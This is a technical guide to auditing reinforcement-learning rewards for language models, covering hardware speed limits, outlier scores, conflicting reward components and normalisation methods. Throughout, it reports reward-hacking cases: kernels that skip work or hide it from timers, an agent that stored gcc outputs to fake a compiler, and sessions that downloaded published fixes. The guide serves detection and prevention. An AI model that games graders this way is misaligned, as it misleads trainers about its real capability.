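Zarov and colleagues searched their whole run for non-finite rewards in each round of auditing. Usually such a value points to a bug, but in one of their methods an infinite value follows from the objective itself. Some of their environments reward growth in wealth, and the objective there is the logarithm of final wealth, which discourages bets that could lose everything. A rollout that does lose everything has a log-wealth of minus infinity, and its advantage would also be minus infinity. They replace the usual advantage with

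$$A = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\text{group mean of } e^{\beta R}} - 1\right],$$

where R is the log-return of the rollout. For a ruined rollout, the exponential term is zero and the advantage is −1/β. With their β of 0.2582 this is −3.87, which equals −√15, the lowest advantage that ordinary normalisation allows in a group of 16. The ruined rollout still gets a strong penalty, and the arithmetic stays finite.

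### What the hardware allows

Some scores have no upper limit in their formula but do have one in practice. A common example is the speed-up of a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics processor), which is the running time of a reference program divided by the kernel's. The hardware sets a minimum running time for the kernel, and therefore a maximum speed-up.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel-writing problems, shows how to calculate the limit. The example multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100:

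- **Arithmetic:** The product takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. The chip can do about 990 trillion per second, so they take at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- **Memory:** Reading both inputs and writing the output moves about 96 MB. At 3.35 TB per second, this takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.

The chip can do both at once, so the larger time is the lower limit. A reported time below 0.138 milliseconds means something is wrong. If the reference program takes 0.2 milliseconds, the largest possible speed-up is 0.2/0.138, or about 1.45. A reported speed-up of 3 would then be impossible, though it might be unremarkable for a problem with a slow reference. The calculation assumes perfect use of the chip, so the lab also investigates times very close to the limit.

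In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, which outside analysts could not verify. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports in an update that the company then admitted some kernels had escaped the correctness check because the system had exploited the evaluation code's handling of memory. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes one way to exploit memory, in which the kernel does nothing and the evaluation reads the kernel's output from memory where the reference program has just written the right answer.

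The company's researchers later published a revised system and a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that loopholes in the original KernelBench allowed fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. When the researchers left out the flawed tasks, their own system's average speed-up on that benchmark fell from 3.13 to 1.49. Their system searches for fast kernels and does not train a policy, but using the same measurement as a training reward would reinforce the same exploits.

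The size of a speed-up is a poor guide to whether it is real. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) attributes speed-ups above 1,000 times, reported in early runs, to exploits of the benchmark. It also lists speed-ups of 125 to 148 times for a very small workload, apparently as genuine. A threshold of 100 would have flagged those and missed many of the fakes that Lange and colleagues found. The hardware limit is more useful because it can be calculated for each problem.

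Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, build this limit into the score. Their benchmark has 235 kernel problems for an Nvidia chip, and each has a least possible time T_min, calculated from the number of operations and the amount of data. If an already optimised baseline takes T_b and the new kernel takes T, the score is

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\min}}{(T - T_{\min}) + (T_b - T_{\min})}.$$

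Matching the baseline earns 0.5 and reaching the hardware limit earns 1. Beyond that limit, the formula stops giving sensible scores. Suppose the hardware limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 80.

| Measured time (microseconds) | Score from the formula |
| --- | --- |
| 80 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 1 |
| 35 | 2 |
| 20 | Undefined, because the denominator is zero |
| 10 | −3 |

One timing exploit can produce a score that is too high, non-finite or negative, depending on how much time it hides. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 would turn the 2 into a perfect score and the −3 into a failure. Lin and colleagues treat any time below the limit as a reason to check both the kernel and the limit.

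They check the limit because a kernel can sometimes beat it legitimately. Their software calculates the limit from the sizes of the matrices and ignores the values in them, but if a matrix consists mostly of repeated values, a kernel may be able to skip much of the work. Chips also usually process 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones, so a kernel that does its arithmetic in 16 bits could beat a limit that assumes 32.

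While building the benchmark, Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of their own system's submissions for reward hacking. Some of these kernels ran work in a separate queue that the timer didn't measure, and others stored the result from the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. In one case, software recorded the kernel's operations to replay them quickly. The first pass computed the right answer, but the recording was empty, so every timed replay did nothing.

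Most cheating kernels do not run faster than the hardware limit. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a detector that flags any runtime more than 10% below the limit, a margin that allows for measurement noise. It seldom fired because few exploits were that fast. A language model that read the code caught many more, including kernels that returned a stored answer or skipped a required step. For one system based on GPT-5.2, the average speed-up was 2.85 with all the checks and would have been 5.34 without them.

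Prompt rules against hacking were not a reliable substitute for these checks. Agentic Kernel Optimization relied on such rules in every agent's prompt. But when the detector's developers added similar rules to four GPT-5-mini systems, the number of kernels flagged for gaming fell for two systems and rose for the other two. The largest rise was from 50 to 95.

Reinforcement learning can also reward a hack whose score looks ordinary. In *Kevin* (2025), a model trained to write kernels sometimes copied the reference program. The copy was correct and ran as fast as the reference, so it earned the reward for a correct answer with a speed-up of 1.0. The researchers changed the grader to give 0 to any submission that called the standard library functions. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for another type of chip, gives credit for speed only when its tools detect the submitted kernel running. This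 tests directly whether the kernel did the computation, which a time limit can't do.

### Scores above the best honest solution

For most tasks, nobody can calculate a maximum score from physics, so the best available guide is what honest solutions have scored. In one Avalon-M1 environment, the policy had to write a C compiler, and the best honest attempt scored 289. Another attempt scored 1,247, more than four times as much.

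Zarov and colleagues found that this compiler contained a table of stored answers. The test programs were in the sandbox by design, along with gcc, a standard C compiler that the build needed for its last steps. The agent ran gcc on the test programs and stored the outputs. To guard against this, the environment tested each compiler again on copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. But the agent's table identified each program by a fingerprint that left out names, comments and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered copies.

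The team then made deeper changes that preserved each program's behaviour, such as writing constants in another form and adding redundant parentheses or empty statements. The share of programs that the table failed to recognise rose from 0% to 98.6%. A real compiler should handle these changes, so its score should barely move. The same test is useful for any suspiciously high score, provided someone can change the inputs without changing what counts as a correct answer. A better fingerprint could also ignore redundant parentheses, so the team considers generating new programs for every build the complete fix.

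A new record is not suspicious by itself. Suppose there are n honest scores on file and m new ones arrive from equally good solutions. If there are no ties, each of the n + m scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that a new one sets the record is

$$P(\text{new record}) = \frac{m}{n + m}.$$

With 20 honest scores on file and a batch of 512 rollouts, there is a 96% chance that at least one rollout beats the best score on file, even if the policy has not improved. An alarm that fires whenever this happens would therefore be almost useless early in a run. The size of the gap is more informative, and a score four times the previous best deserves attention.

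A small gap can also be meaningful when the comparison is good. In a cricket-betting environment, the policy won 61.8% of its bets, while well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the model having memorized match results during earlier training. A gap of 4.3 percentage points could easily be luck over 50 bets, and it reaches two standard errors only after about 530 independent bets.

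Sometimes comparing rollouts is enough to reveal the cause. In a set of software-repair tasks, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the original repository or the published fix from the internet. All the scores were within the formula's range, but these sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Someone has to settle such cases by looking at what the policy produced. Zarov and colleagues did this for the three best sessions in each environment, reconstructing the submitted program from the record of edits and checking what it did. The score of a legitimate solution becomes the new reference point. If the solution isn't legitimate, the reviewer can usually tell from the edits which part of the environment needs repair.

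### Learned reward models

When no program can check an answer, trainers often use a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgments to predict which output people would prefer. Its scores have no natural limits. A common training method treats the difference between two scores as a statement about probability:

$$P(\text{people prefer } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

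Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predicted preference probabilities, so a score of 100 means nothing on its own. A difference of 1 between two outputs' scores implies that people would prefer the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and a difference of 7 implies 99.9%.

A practical range check is to score a fixed set of texts, including good human answers and trivial ones, and compare each rollout's score with theirs. If good human answers average 2 and a rollout scores 9, the reward model predicts that people would prefer the rollout 999 times out of 1,000. Human judgments are rarely that unanimous, so the high score probably reflects a flaw in the reward model more than the quality of the answer. The fixed texts need new scores whenever the reward model changes, because retraining can shift the whole scale.

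Extreme scores are likely because the policy produces many outputs unlike anything people have judged. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the reward model learned from at most 60,000 human judgments, while the policy generated about 2 million outputs, so it had many chances to produce texts that the reward model overrated.

Human preference scores can also exceed an honest benchmark for the wrong reason. In the same work, labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. This worried the researchers, who checked the summaries and found that most consisted of sentences copied from the source. The copying rate was 71% for the posts and 98% for the articles.

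A trivial policy, copying the first three sentences of the source, helped to explain the result. It also beat the human summaries for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, and the researchers suspect that labellers worked quickly by checking mainly for copying. The copied summaries did have one real advantage, as they were usually accurate. In a small check, the researchers found that 26 of 30 summaries of posts and 29 of 30 summaries of articles were accurate.

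Some trainers map a learned score to a fixed interval, for example by replacing it with the predicted probability that people would prefer the output to a reference answer. This prevents one huge score from dominating the average, but it hides extreme values much as clipping does. Scores 7 and 12 points above the reference answer's become 0.9991 and 0.99999. If every rollout in a group scores in that region, dividing by the standard deviation turns these tiny differences into full-sized advantages, and the policy keeps learning from the part of the scale where the reward model is least reliable. The raw score therefore has to be logged here too.

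## What does it mean when reward components contradict one another?

Two components of a reward can push the policy in opposite directions even when every score is within its expected range. On the median task, a test score might favour programs that handle every case, while a brevity score favours programs that skip some. Training uses only the sum, so the conflict is invisible unless the log records each component separately.

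Some conflicts are faults and others are facts about the task.

| Conflict | What it indicates | Measurement that identifies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real trade-off | More of one quality costs some of the other | Negative correlation within groups, though some rollouts do well on both |
| Incompatible requirements | A mistake in the specification | No rollout meets both, and nobody can write one that does |
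| Opposite trends | The policy is collecting an easy component at the expense of a hard one | One component's mean rises during training while another's falls |
| Drowning | Scale or timing gives one component nearly all the influence | One component's share of the total variance is close to 1 |
| Disagreeing graders | At least one of two graders of the same property is wrong | The two give different scores to the same outputs, and hand labels show which is right |

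### Measuring a conflict within a group

Suppose a group of four rollouts gets these scores for correctness and brevity, with equal weights.

| Rollout | Correctness | Brevity | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the two components is −0.99, so they conflict almost completely. The correlation doesn't show which one has more influence on the total. For that, divide the variance of the total R among the components:

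$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_k r_k,\, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Here $r_k$ is a component and $w_k$ is its weight. The shares add up to 1, but a component that moves against the total has a negative share.

In this group, correctness has a variance of 0.25, brevity has a variance of 0.125, and their covariance is −0.175. The variance of the total is 0.25 + 0.125 − 2 × 0.175 = 0.025. Correctness has a share of (0.25 − 0.175)/0.025 = 3, and brevity has a share of (0.125 − 0.175)/0.025 = −2. Large shares with opposite signs mean that the components mostly cancel. The variance of the total is a tenth of the variance of correctness, although right answers still score higher on average, at 1.15 compared with 0.85 for wrong answers.

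If brevity has weight w, right answers average 1 + 0.15w and wrong answers average 0.85w, so wrong answers score higher on average once w exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. At w = 2, the shares are reversed, with −2 for correctness and 3 for brevity. If correctness is either 0 or 1, its share is negative exactly when right answers have a lower average total than wrong ones, so the sign of that share is useful to log.

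These measurements have to be made within groups, because the trainer compares only rollouts of the same task. Suppose that on an easy task, three rollouts are right and score 0.8 for brevity, while one is wrong and scores 0.9. On a hard task, one is right and scores 0.1, while three are wrong and score 0.2. Within each task, the correlation between correctness and brevity is −1. Pooling all eight rollouts would hide this conflict, giving a correlation of +0.38, because answers to the easy task are both shorter and more often right.

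### Real trade-offs and impossible pairs

In the Nvidia paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition mathematics, giving one point for a right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They tested the models on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The results below come from their own training method, which normalises each reward component separately.

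| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Over the limit before | Over the limit after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 0.1% |

Before training, the smallest model broke the length limit on more than nine responses in ten. After training, it nearly always met the limit and its accuracy had barely changed, so frequent violations before training don't show that the two goals are incompatible. The other two models lost 2.3 and 6.8 points of accuracy, which looks like a real trade-off. The loss caused by the limit may be larger, since training on mathematics without it might have raised accuracy. Measurements can't settle whether shorter answers are worth that loss, so the designer has to decide and set the weights accordingly.

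No response can satisfy both components of an impossible pair. Suppose one component gives a point for a response that contains only code, and another gives a point for an explanation before the code. A rollout can earn either point but not both. If every rollout in a group earns one, all the totals are 1. They then look like totals from a task that the policy has either mastered or can't do, even when the component log shows that the rollouts earned different points.

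A lack of rollouts that satisfy both components is, by itself, weak evidence that the components conflict. If none of 512 independent rollouts satisfies both, the true rate of joint success could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Writing a reference solution is a better test, because one output that earns full marks on both components proves they are compatible. If nobody can write one, the next step is to read the two rules side by side.

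### Easy components rise first

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the smallest model's length score nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. Accuracy later recovered, so an early dip doesn't prove that a run has failed. With ordinary GRPO, however, accuracy began to fall again after about 400 steps.

Giving the easy component a lower weight worked poorly as a remedy. For the 7B model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of overlong responses, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

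In the extreme case, mentioned earlier, the format reward reaches 1 while accuracy stays at 0. Verma calls this the incentive working as designed, because the policy can learn the format long before it can solve the task. Giving format a small weight does not prevent this. When every rollout in a group fails the tests and only some have the right format, format accounts for all of the reward variance, whatever its weight. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives it full-sized advantages, just as it did for the thousandth of a point for brevity.

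A search agent that Verma trained shows a less obvious version. The policy answered questions by sending queries to a search tool, and its reward combined five components:

- **Correctness:** F1, a score for the overlap between the policy's answer and the correct one
- **Grounding:** the overlap between the answer and the passages the tool returned
- **Penalties:** one each for the number of tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls

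Around step 500, the policy answered 26.8% of held-out questions with an exact match. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, even though the training score was 0.50 and grounding was about 88%. At step 1,302 the responses became extremely long and the run broke down. Verma doubled the length limit, but the same thing happened at step 1,416, so he concluded that the limit was not the cause.

He blames adding the components together, because the other components contributed to the total whether or not the answer was right. An answer copied from a retrieved passage counts as grounded even if it answers a different question. At step 1,000, the policy was making about one query per question, which keeps the penalties low but is too few for questions that need two facts from different places.

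This explanation is plausible, but the evidence isn't enough to confirm it. Verma describes the 0.50 as the F1 reward in one chapter and as the score of the five-part reward in another. If F1 stayed at 0.50 while exact matches fell, the conflict was mainly between two measures of correctness. For example, "Paris, France" has an F1 of 0.67 when the expected answer is "Paris", but it isn't an exact match. A separate curve for each component would distinguish the two explanations. The 6.9-point drop is also smaller than the unexplained gap between two later evaluations of his best checkpoint, which gave 30.8% and 23.1%.

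### A minor component can take over

The clearest case of drowning comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a policy carries out chores through text commands. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, gave language models 10 points for completing a task and none for failing. At each step, the policy also had to predict features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program checked the prediction and gave it an accuracy Φ between 0 and 1. The extra reward was the change in that accuracy, multiplied by a small weight:

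$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Summing these rewards over an episode cancels the intermediate terms and leaves λ times the difference between the last accuracy and the first. The total effect is therefore at most 0.1 points, one hundredth of the reward for success.

The four-billion-parameter model nevertheless learned to predict its next observation perfectly while completing no tasks. Its success rate peaked at 34% at training step 25 and reached zero by step 85. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached zero at step 30, and the 8-billion-parameter model at step 65. By the end, episodes ran to the 50-step limit while the policy stayed where the next observation was easy to predict. The paper's title refers to the philosophical puzzle of why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

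The cause is again the division by the standard deviation. When every rollout in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all of them. A small penalty for invalid actions can still vary, but if the prediction reward varies much more, the advantage is approximately

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s},$$

where $s_i$ is the prediction score before weighting. The weight cancels, so a smaller λ changes nothing. Wang tested weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less. The process also feeds itself, because a policy that succeeds less often produces more groups in which only predictions matter.

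Further runs with the 4B model removed one ingredient at a time.

| Prediction reward | Other changes | Final success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | None | 49.5% |
| Yes | None | 1.0% |
| Yes | No division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No | No division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Yes | Groups with only failures left out | 39.6% |
| Random values with the same variance | None | 23.4% |

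The random values lowered success a lot, but not to zero, probably because the policy had no way to increase them. Without the division, the prediction reward neither helped nor hurt. Most of these figures come from single runs with a standard error of about three points, so only the large differences are reliable. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher.

Variance shares reveal this problem only if they are computed for each group and then averaged. In a group where two of four rollouts succeed, the task reward has a standard deviation of 5 and the prediction total has a standard deviation of at most 0.1, so prediction's share is about 2% at most. In a group where all four fail, its share can be close to 100%. Pooling the variances would obscure the second kind of group because the first has much larger variance. The groups should count equally because a trainer that divides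 by the standard deviation gives both kinds of group updates of similar size.

Leaving out the division can cause the opposite problem. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model to call tools, with a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. Without the division, the correctness reward rose as high as with their own method, but none of the model's test outputs had the right format, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO. They interpret this as instability. A simpler explanation may be that the correctness score drowned out the format score, because its wider scale allows up to 36 times the variance, and groups of outputs that differ only in format no longer get a full-sized update. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, also warns that high-variance components can dominate a summed reward despite the designer's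 weights.

### Two graders of the same property

When two graders are meant to measure the same thing, a disagreement between them is evidence of error, not a trade-off to balance. Gupta and Joshi report error rates on MATH-500 for a rule-based checker and a language-model judge. At those rates, the two would disagree on about 28% of answers if their errors were independent and the policy were right half the time.

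The direction of a disagreement is more informative than its rate. If the rules accept an answer that the judge rejects, the answer is right, because these rules never accept a wrong one. If the judge accepts an answer that the rules reject, the answer is wrong about 79% of the time. That percentage depends on the policy's success rate, so someone should label a fresh sample of each kind of disagreement as training proceeds.

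Adding the two scores together is a poor compromise, because a wrong answer that the judge wrongly accepts still gets half the points. It is usually better to repair one grader, or to reward an answer only when both graders accept it, although the second option rejects more right answers. Agreement between the graders is also only limited evidence that an answer is right, because two graders that share a fault will agree on the same wrong answers.

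### Paying for other qualities only when the answer is right

Many conflicts arise because the policy can earn the secondary components without solving the task. A gate prevents this by awarding them only for correct answers. In the group of four, the totals become 1.1, 0, 1.2 and 0. A wrong answer can no longer outscore a right one at any positive weight on brevity, though the shorter of two right answers still scores higher. The variance shares change from 3 and −2 to 0.87 and 0.13.

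Verma uses a gate that opens gradually:

$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,S, \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F}}$$

Here F is the F1 score and S is the sum of the secondary rewards and penalties. The factor multiplying S is 0 for an entirely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Partly right answers therefore get some credit for good search behaviour.

This formula needs its own range check because S can be negative. If the penalties bring S below about −1.37, a perfect answer gets a total below 0, which is lower than the total for a completely wrong answer. Gating the penalties also means that a wrong answer gets no extra penalty, however many searches the policy makes. It may be safer to cap the penalties, or to leave the penalty for malformed calls outside the gate.

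Verma reports that the gate stopped the reward hacking. A run without the gate did not collapse but performed worse, and a run with only the F1 reward collapsed around step 600 after making far too many tool calls. So the secondary components were useful in his runs, although he never completed the experiments that would show which ones.

In a more controlled test, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model with two versions of a length reward, one given for every short response and one given only for short responses that were also correct.

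| Training method | Length reward paid for | AIME accuracy | Over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | All short responses | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Right answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation | All short responses | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Separate normalisation | Right answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Gating gave accuracy priority over length. Accuracy rose by 3.1 and 4.6 points, but more responses broke the length limit. The weight on length also became easier to use, since lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses.

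Strict gating fails when the policy rarely succeeds. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no success. With a strict gate, every rollout in those groups scores zero, whether or not its format is right, so the group provides no signal. The policy can get stuck if the grader can read only correctly formatted answers. It then has to learn the format before it can earn any reward for correctness, but the gate withholds the format reward until an answer is graded correct.

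Verma suggests first training on worked examples, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. Format can also be rewarded without a gate until the policy has learned it, but the timing of the reward's removal matters. When Wang reduced the prediction reward to zero during the early rise in success, the run survived and ended at 40.1%. A slower reduction failed because success began to fall while λ was still 0.068. Since the division cancels the weight, a gradual reduction may have little effect until the weight is almost zero.

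### Treating a secondary goal as a limit

If a designer only needs answers to stay below a certain length, there is no reason to keep rewarding shorter ones. The goal can then be a constraint: maximise correctness while keeping the average length ℓ at or below a limit L. One standard method uses a penalty whose weight μ changes during training:

$$R = c - \mu\,(\ell - L), \qquad \mu \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \mu + \eta\,(\bar{\ell} - L)\bigr)$$

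Here c is correctness, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the latest batch, and η controls how quickly the weight changes. The weight rises while answers are too long on average and falls when they are short enough. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier method, Safe RLHF, that similarly adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness during training.

If the weight keeps rising while the average stays above the limit, the limit may be incompatible with the task. If the weight settles, its value is the correctness lost to the constraint, in points per token. But the problem from ALFWorld remains under a constraint. When all the rollouts in a group are wrong, dividing by the standard deviation cancels μ just as it cancelled λ, so the adaptive weight has no effect on that group.

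Another option is to remove the secondary goal from the reward. Wang did this with the prediction task, instead training the model directly on the correct predictions as ordinary text. Success averaged about 61% over three runs of the 4B model, but training on shuffled predictions gave about 62%, so the benefit didn't come from learning to predict. This alternative also has risks, since success collapsed to zero in two of three runs of the 8B model on the correct predictions.

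### Normalising each component separately

Nvidia's method is called GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It computes an advantage for each component before combining them:

$$A = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k - \text{group mean of } r_k}{\text{group standard deviation of } r_k}$$

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO loses information by adding the reward components before normalising them. With two rollouts and two components worth a point each, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. Their method normalises each component separately, then rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch. This makes the second pair's advantages twice as large as the first pair's, because the better rollout in the second pair scores higher on both components.

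In the tool-calling experiment, the 1.5B model's average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, averaged over five runs. Its rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In the mathematics experiment, GDPO beat GRPO on AIME by 2.3 to 6.3 points. On programming tasks with three reward components, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

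Verma came to the opposite conclusion, arguing that normalising components separately removes the priority of correctness, and that components which move together or against each other produce contradictory updates. The group of four shows that the concern is justified.

| Rollout | Advantage when components are added first | Advantage when each is normalised first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (right) | +0.63 | −0.13 |
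| 2 (wrong) | −0.63 | +0.13 |
| 3 (right) | +1.26 | +0.15 |
| 4 (wrong) | −1.26 | −0.15 |

In the last column, the right answers score barely higher on average than the wrong ones, and rollout 1 gets a negative advantage despite being right. Brevity varied less than correctness in this group, so putting both on the same scale raised brevity's relative weight to 1.41. That is just below 1.43, the weight at which the wrong answers would score higher on average.

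One of the Nvidia paper's own examples has a similar problem. Three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so their totals are equal and GRPO gives no signal. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but the advantages it gives for the two components are exact opposites, so with equal weights they sum to zero.

Unequal weights largely answer the objection about priority. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so if a designer gives brevity a weight of 0.1, the advantages in the table become about +0.9 for both right answers and about −0.9 for both wrong ones.

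Verma's experiments are weak evidence against Nvidia's method. He tested his own procedure, which has the same initials, on the five-part reward of his search agent. Of the procedure's four versions, the first failed without a recorded measurement, the second crashed, the third ran out of memory at around step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. These results can't separate the effect of normalisation from other faults. His reward also already had a gate, which may have left less for separate normalisation to improve. Search doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses Nvidia's method to train a system that answers questions with a search engine.

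In the ALFWorld experiments, Wang also tried normalising the prediction reward separately and capping its contribution at λ. The policy no longer collapsed, but two runs ended with success rates of 27.9% and 32.1%, both below comparable runs without the prediction reward. When every rollout in a group fails, separate normalisation still enlarges small differences in prediction, and only the weight λ limits their effect. A format reward likewise outweighs the correctness reward when no rollout is correct.

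On present evidence, separate normalisation is worth trying when the components measure different things and the policy already solves some tasks. A first test needs no training and only a few hundred logged rollouts. It involves computing the advantages with and without separate normalisation, then comparing the average advantage of right and wrong answers in each case. If the gap nearly disappears under separate normalisation, the secondary components need lower weights or a gate.

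## What does it mean when every rollout gets a perfect score?

Perfect scores also accumulate when nothing is wrong. *DAPO* reports that during ordinary training on competition mathematics, the number of problems the policy solved on every attempt kept increasing. Each update is therefore based on fewer problems and becomes noisier. The system replaces the solved problems by sampling more until every group of attempts in the batch has mixed results. The researchers added their techniques one at a time, and this one, added last, raised the AIME 2024 score from 42% to 50%.

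Replacing unanimous groups also hides universal success from the log, because a batch of mixed groups has a mean below 1 no matter how many tasks the policy has solved. If a share u of groups is unanimous, the trainer must sample 1/(1 − u) groups for each one it keeps, which is two when u is 50% and ten when u is 90%. If every group is perfect, the batch never fills. A universal perfect score therefore looks like a slow or stalled run, so the log should show how many all-correct and all-wrong groups were discarded, counted separately.

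*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how quickly groups whose rollouts all get the same score normally become more common. In a standard GRPO run on the mathematics dataset MATH, with eight rollouts per group, the share of these groups rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. These figures include groups in which every rollout failed, so the share of perfect groups was smaller.

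Saturation is one of five common explanations for universal success. The table gives the usual pattern for each, though individual runs can differ.

| Explanation | How the score rises | Output length and variety | Held-out evaluation | Deciding test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturation | Gradually, through mixed groups | Answers to one task may converge, but answers to different tasks still differ | Rises along with the reward | New tasks of the same kind and a trusted grader |
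| Grader that accepts anything | In one step, on every task that uses the grader | No change at first | No change at first | An empty answer, sent to the live grader |
| Leaked answer | High from the start if the answer is in plain view, otherwise gradually | Less working, more reading of files or web pages | Lower where the leak is absent | The same tasks with the leak closed |
| Hack that has spread | Slowly, then quickly, as in honest learning | Often shorter, with the same trick on many tasks | Flat or falling | Reading the rollouts and changing the inputs |
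| Repeated or memorised tasks | With each pass over the tasks, or high from the start | Answers to each task become nearly identical | High on old tasks, lower on new ones | New or altered tasks |

### What the speed of the rise can show

Because a group of eight failures produces no update, training on one task alone can't turn eight failures into eight successes without some mixed groups on the way. The equation of Rad and colleagues gives an idea of how long this stage should last. If p is the success rate, it grows at p(1 − p) times the gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers. With an accurate grader, that gap is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so, up to a constant,

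$$\dot p = p(1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Under this equation, a success rate that rises from 1% to 99% is between 10% and 90% for about two thirds of that time. In that range, at least 57% of groups of eight rollouts have mixed results.

If a new version of the grader accepts everything, this stage is missing. Every group becomes perfect from one step to the next, including groups for tasks the policy had never solved. Rescoring some saved failures is an easy way to confirm the cause. The saved rollouts are unchanged, so if they failed yesterday and pass today, the grader or its environment has changed.

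A gradual climb is much weaker evidence of honesty, because an exploit that earns full marks follows the same curve if everything else fails.

Genuine learning can also be abrupt. Suppose the policy can already do the mathematics, but the grader only accepts answers in a box. Once the policy learns to use the box, many failures can become successes within a few steps. The mixed stage is also easy to miss on a single task, because the trainer returns to each task only occasionally. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the steps in a run at which each prompt produced a mixed group of eight rollouts, and found an average of 5.26 for easy prompts and 3.13 for those it classed as learnable. Because each task has so few informative steps, the share of mixed groups is easier to track across a whole environment.

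Simulated evolution has produced sudden perfect scores of both kinds. Evolutionary algorithms keep and vary the candidates with the best scores, so they find scoring faults much as reinforcement learning does. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from researchers who ran into them. In one from 1997, a researcher set out to evolve software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The researcher expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. The software applied so much force that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or pilot, so the software got a perfect score.

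A range check would have caught this if it had been applied to the force rather than the score. Stopping an aircraft of mass m from speed v within a distance d takes an average force of mv²/(2d). For 20 tonnes, 60 metres per second and 100 metres, that is 360,000 newtons, so a recorded force of zero is impossible.

In another case, programs had to produce output that matched a set of target files. After several generations, many candidates had perfect scores even though their code was clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files from a shared folder, and the test then gave full marks to that candidate and all the others, even though the others had not changed. The same could happen in reinforcement learning if rollouts share files. Zarov and colleagues had to fix conflicts over shared paths, counters or graders in 24 environment repositories, though those conflicts were between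 agents working on the same task. Rerunning a few of the perfect rollouts, each alone in a clean sandbox, would show whether their scores depend on changes made by another rollout.

Some suspicious results in the collection turned out to be valid. In one case, an algorithm had to learn a multiplexer, a circuit that forwards one chosen input signal, and it found a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters expected a bug in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible input. It was correct on all of them because it made use of the order in which the system evaluated its rules.

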